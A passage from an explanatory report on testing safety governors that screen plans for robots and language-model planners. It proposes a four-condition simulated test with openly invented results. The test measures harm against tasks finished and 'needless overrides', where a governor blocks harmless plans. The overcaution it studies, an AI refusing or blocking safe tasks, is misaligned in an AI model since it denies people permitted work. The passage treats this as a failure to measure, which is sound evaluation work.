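The remedy is to report both harm and task completion. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) reports hazardous actions, goals met, safe tasks wrongly refused and rounds of replanning. Its planner, which a logic program checks, produced no plans with hazardous actions and had the best overall task completion of the systems compared. Google DeepMind reports safe task completion, which a robot cannot improve by doing nothing. Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved this measure by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people, according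 to Infobae.

A test can also count harm that the robot fails to prevent, as in the Bristol rescues, where a robot that always stopped would have saved nobody.

### An illustrative test of the list

The following design would measure both losses. It is only an illustration, and its results are invented.

A simulated robot shares a floor with a person and can walk to any of 120 points. There are 100 scenes with a hazard and 100 without. The governor and its rules stay the same throughout, but each scene runs four times with different options:

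- The governor receives only the planner's shortlist.
- It starts with the shortlist and can request more options.
- It examines all 120 points while the person keeps walking.
- It examines all 120 points while the simulation waits.

After each run, the tester resets the simulation to the moment of decision and runs every option to find the harm it would really have done. The tester uses these results to calculate the choice loss and the list loss, and to identify needless overrides, where the governor blocked or replaced a plan that would have harmed nobody.

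| Options | Harm, in 100 hazard scenes | Time to decide | Tasks finished, of 200 | Needless overrides, in 100 safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | 40 | 0.1 s | 150 | 4 |
| Extra options on request | 18 | 0.3 s | 160 | 4 |
| All options, person walking | 26 | 2 s | 140 | 7 |
| All options, simulation waiting | 10 | 2 s | 165 | 7 |

Requesting options prevented harm in at least 22 scenes, so the shortlist was at fault in those scenes. The full list prevented at least 8 more harms when the simulation waited, so the option generator had missed safer options. When the person kept walking, the delay caused harm in at least 16 scenes. This robot should therefore request a few options instead of examining them all. The replays would show whether a safer action existed in the last 10 harmful scenes, and if one did, the governor chose badly.

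Other results would point to different problems:

- If harm stays the same in all four versions, the list is probably not the problem. Either the governor predicts or ranks badly, or nothing safer is possible.
- If harm falls only with the full list, the generator is looking in the wrong places.
- If harm falls but unfinished tasks and needless overrides rise, the governor may have become more cautious without finding better actions.
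- If harm rises with a longer list even when the simulation waits, the predictions are probably at fault. Suppose the governor mistakes 2% of harmful actions for safe ones. A list of 5 harmful actions has a 10% chance of containing one that looks safe, and a list of 120 has a 91% chance.

"All options" here means all the options in the simulator. If nobody had added a spoken warning, for example, the list loss would look smaller than it is. Tests on physical robots would need many more runs, because nobody can return a real scene to exactly the same state.

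A language model has too many possible plans to list, but a tester could add one good plan written by a person to the model's own list. If the governor picks the added plan over the model's, the fault was in the model's list; otherwise it was in the governor. Cui and colleagues already have a reference answer for every task, so they could run this test by having each model choose between its own proposal and the reference.
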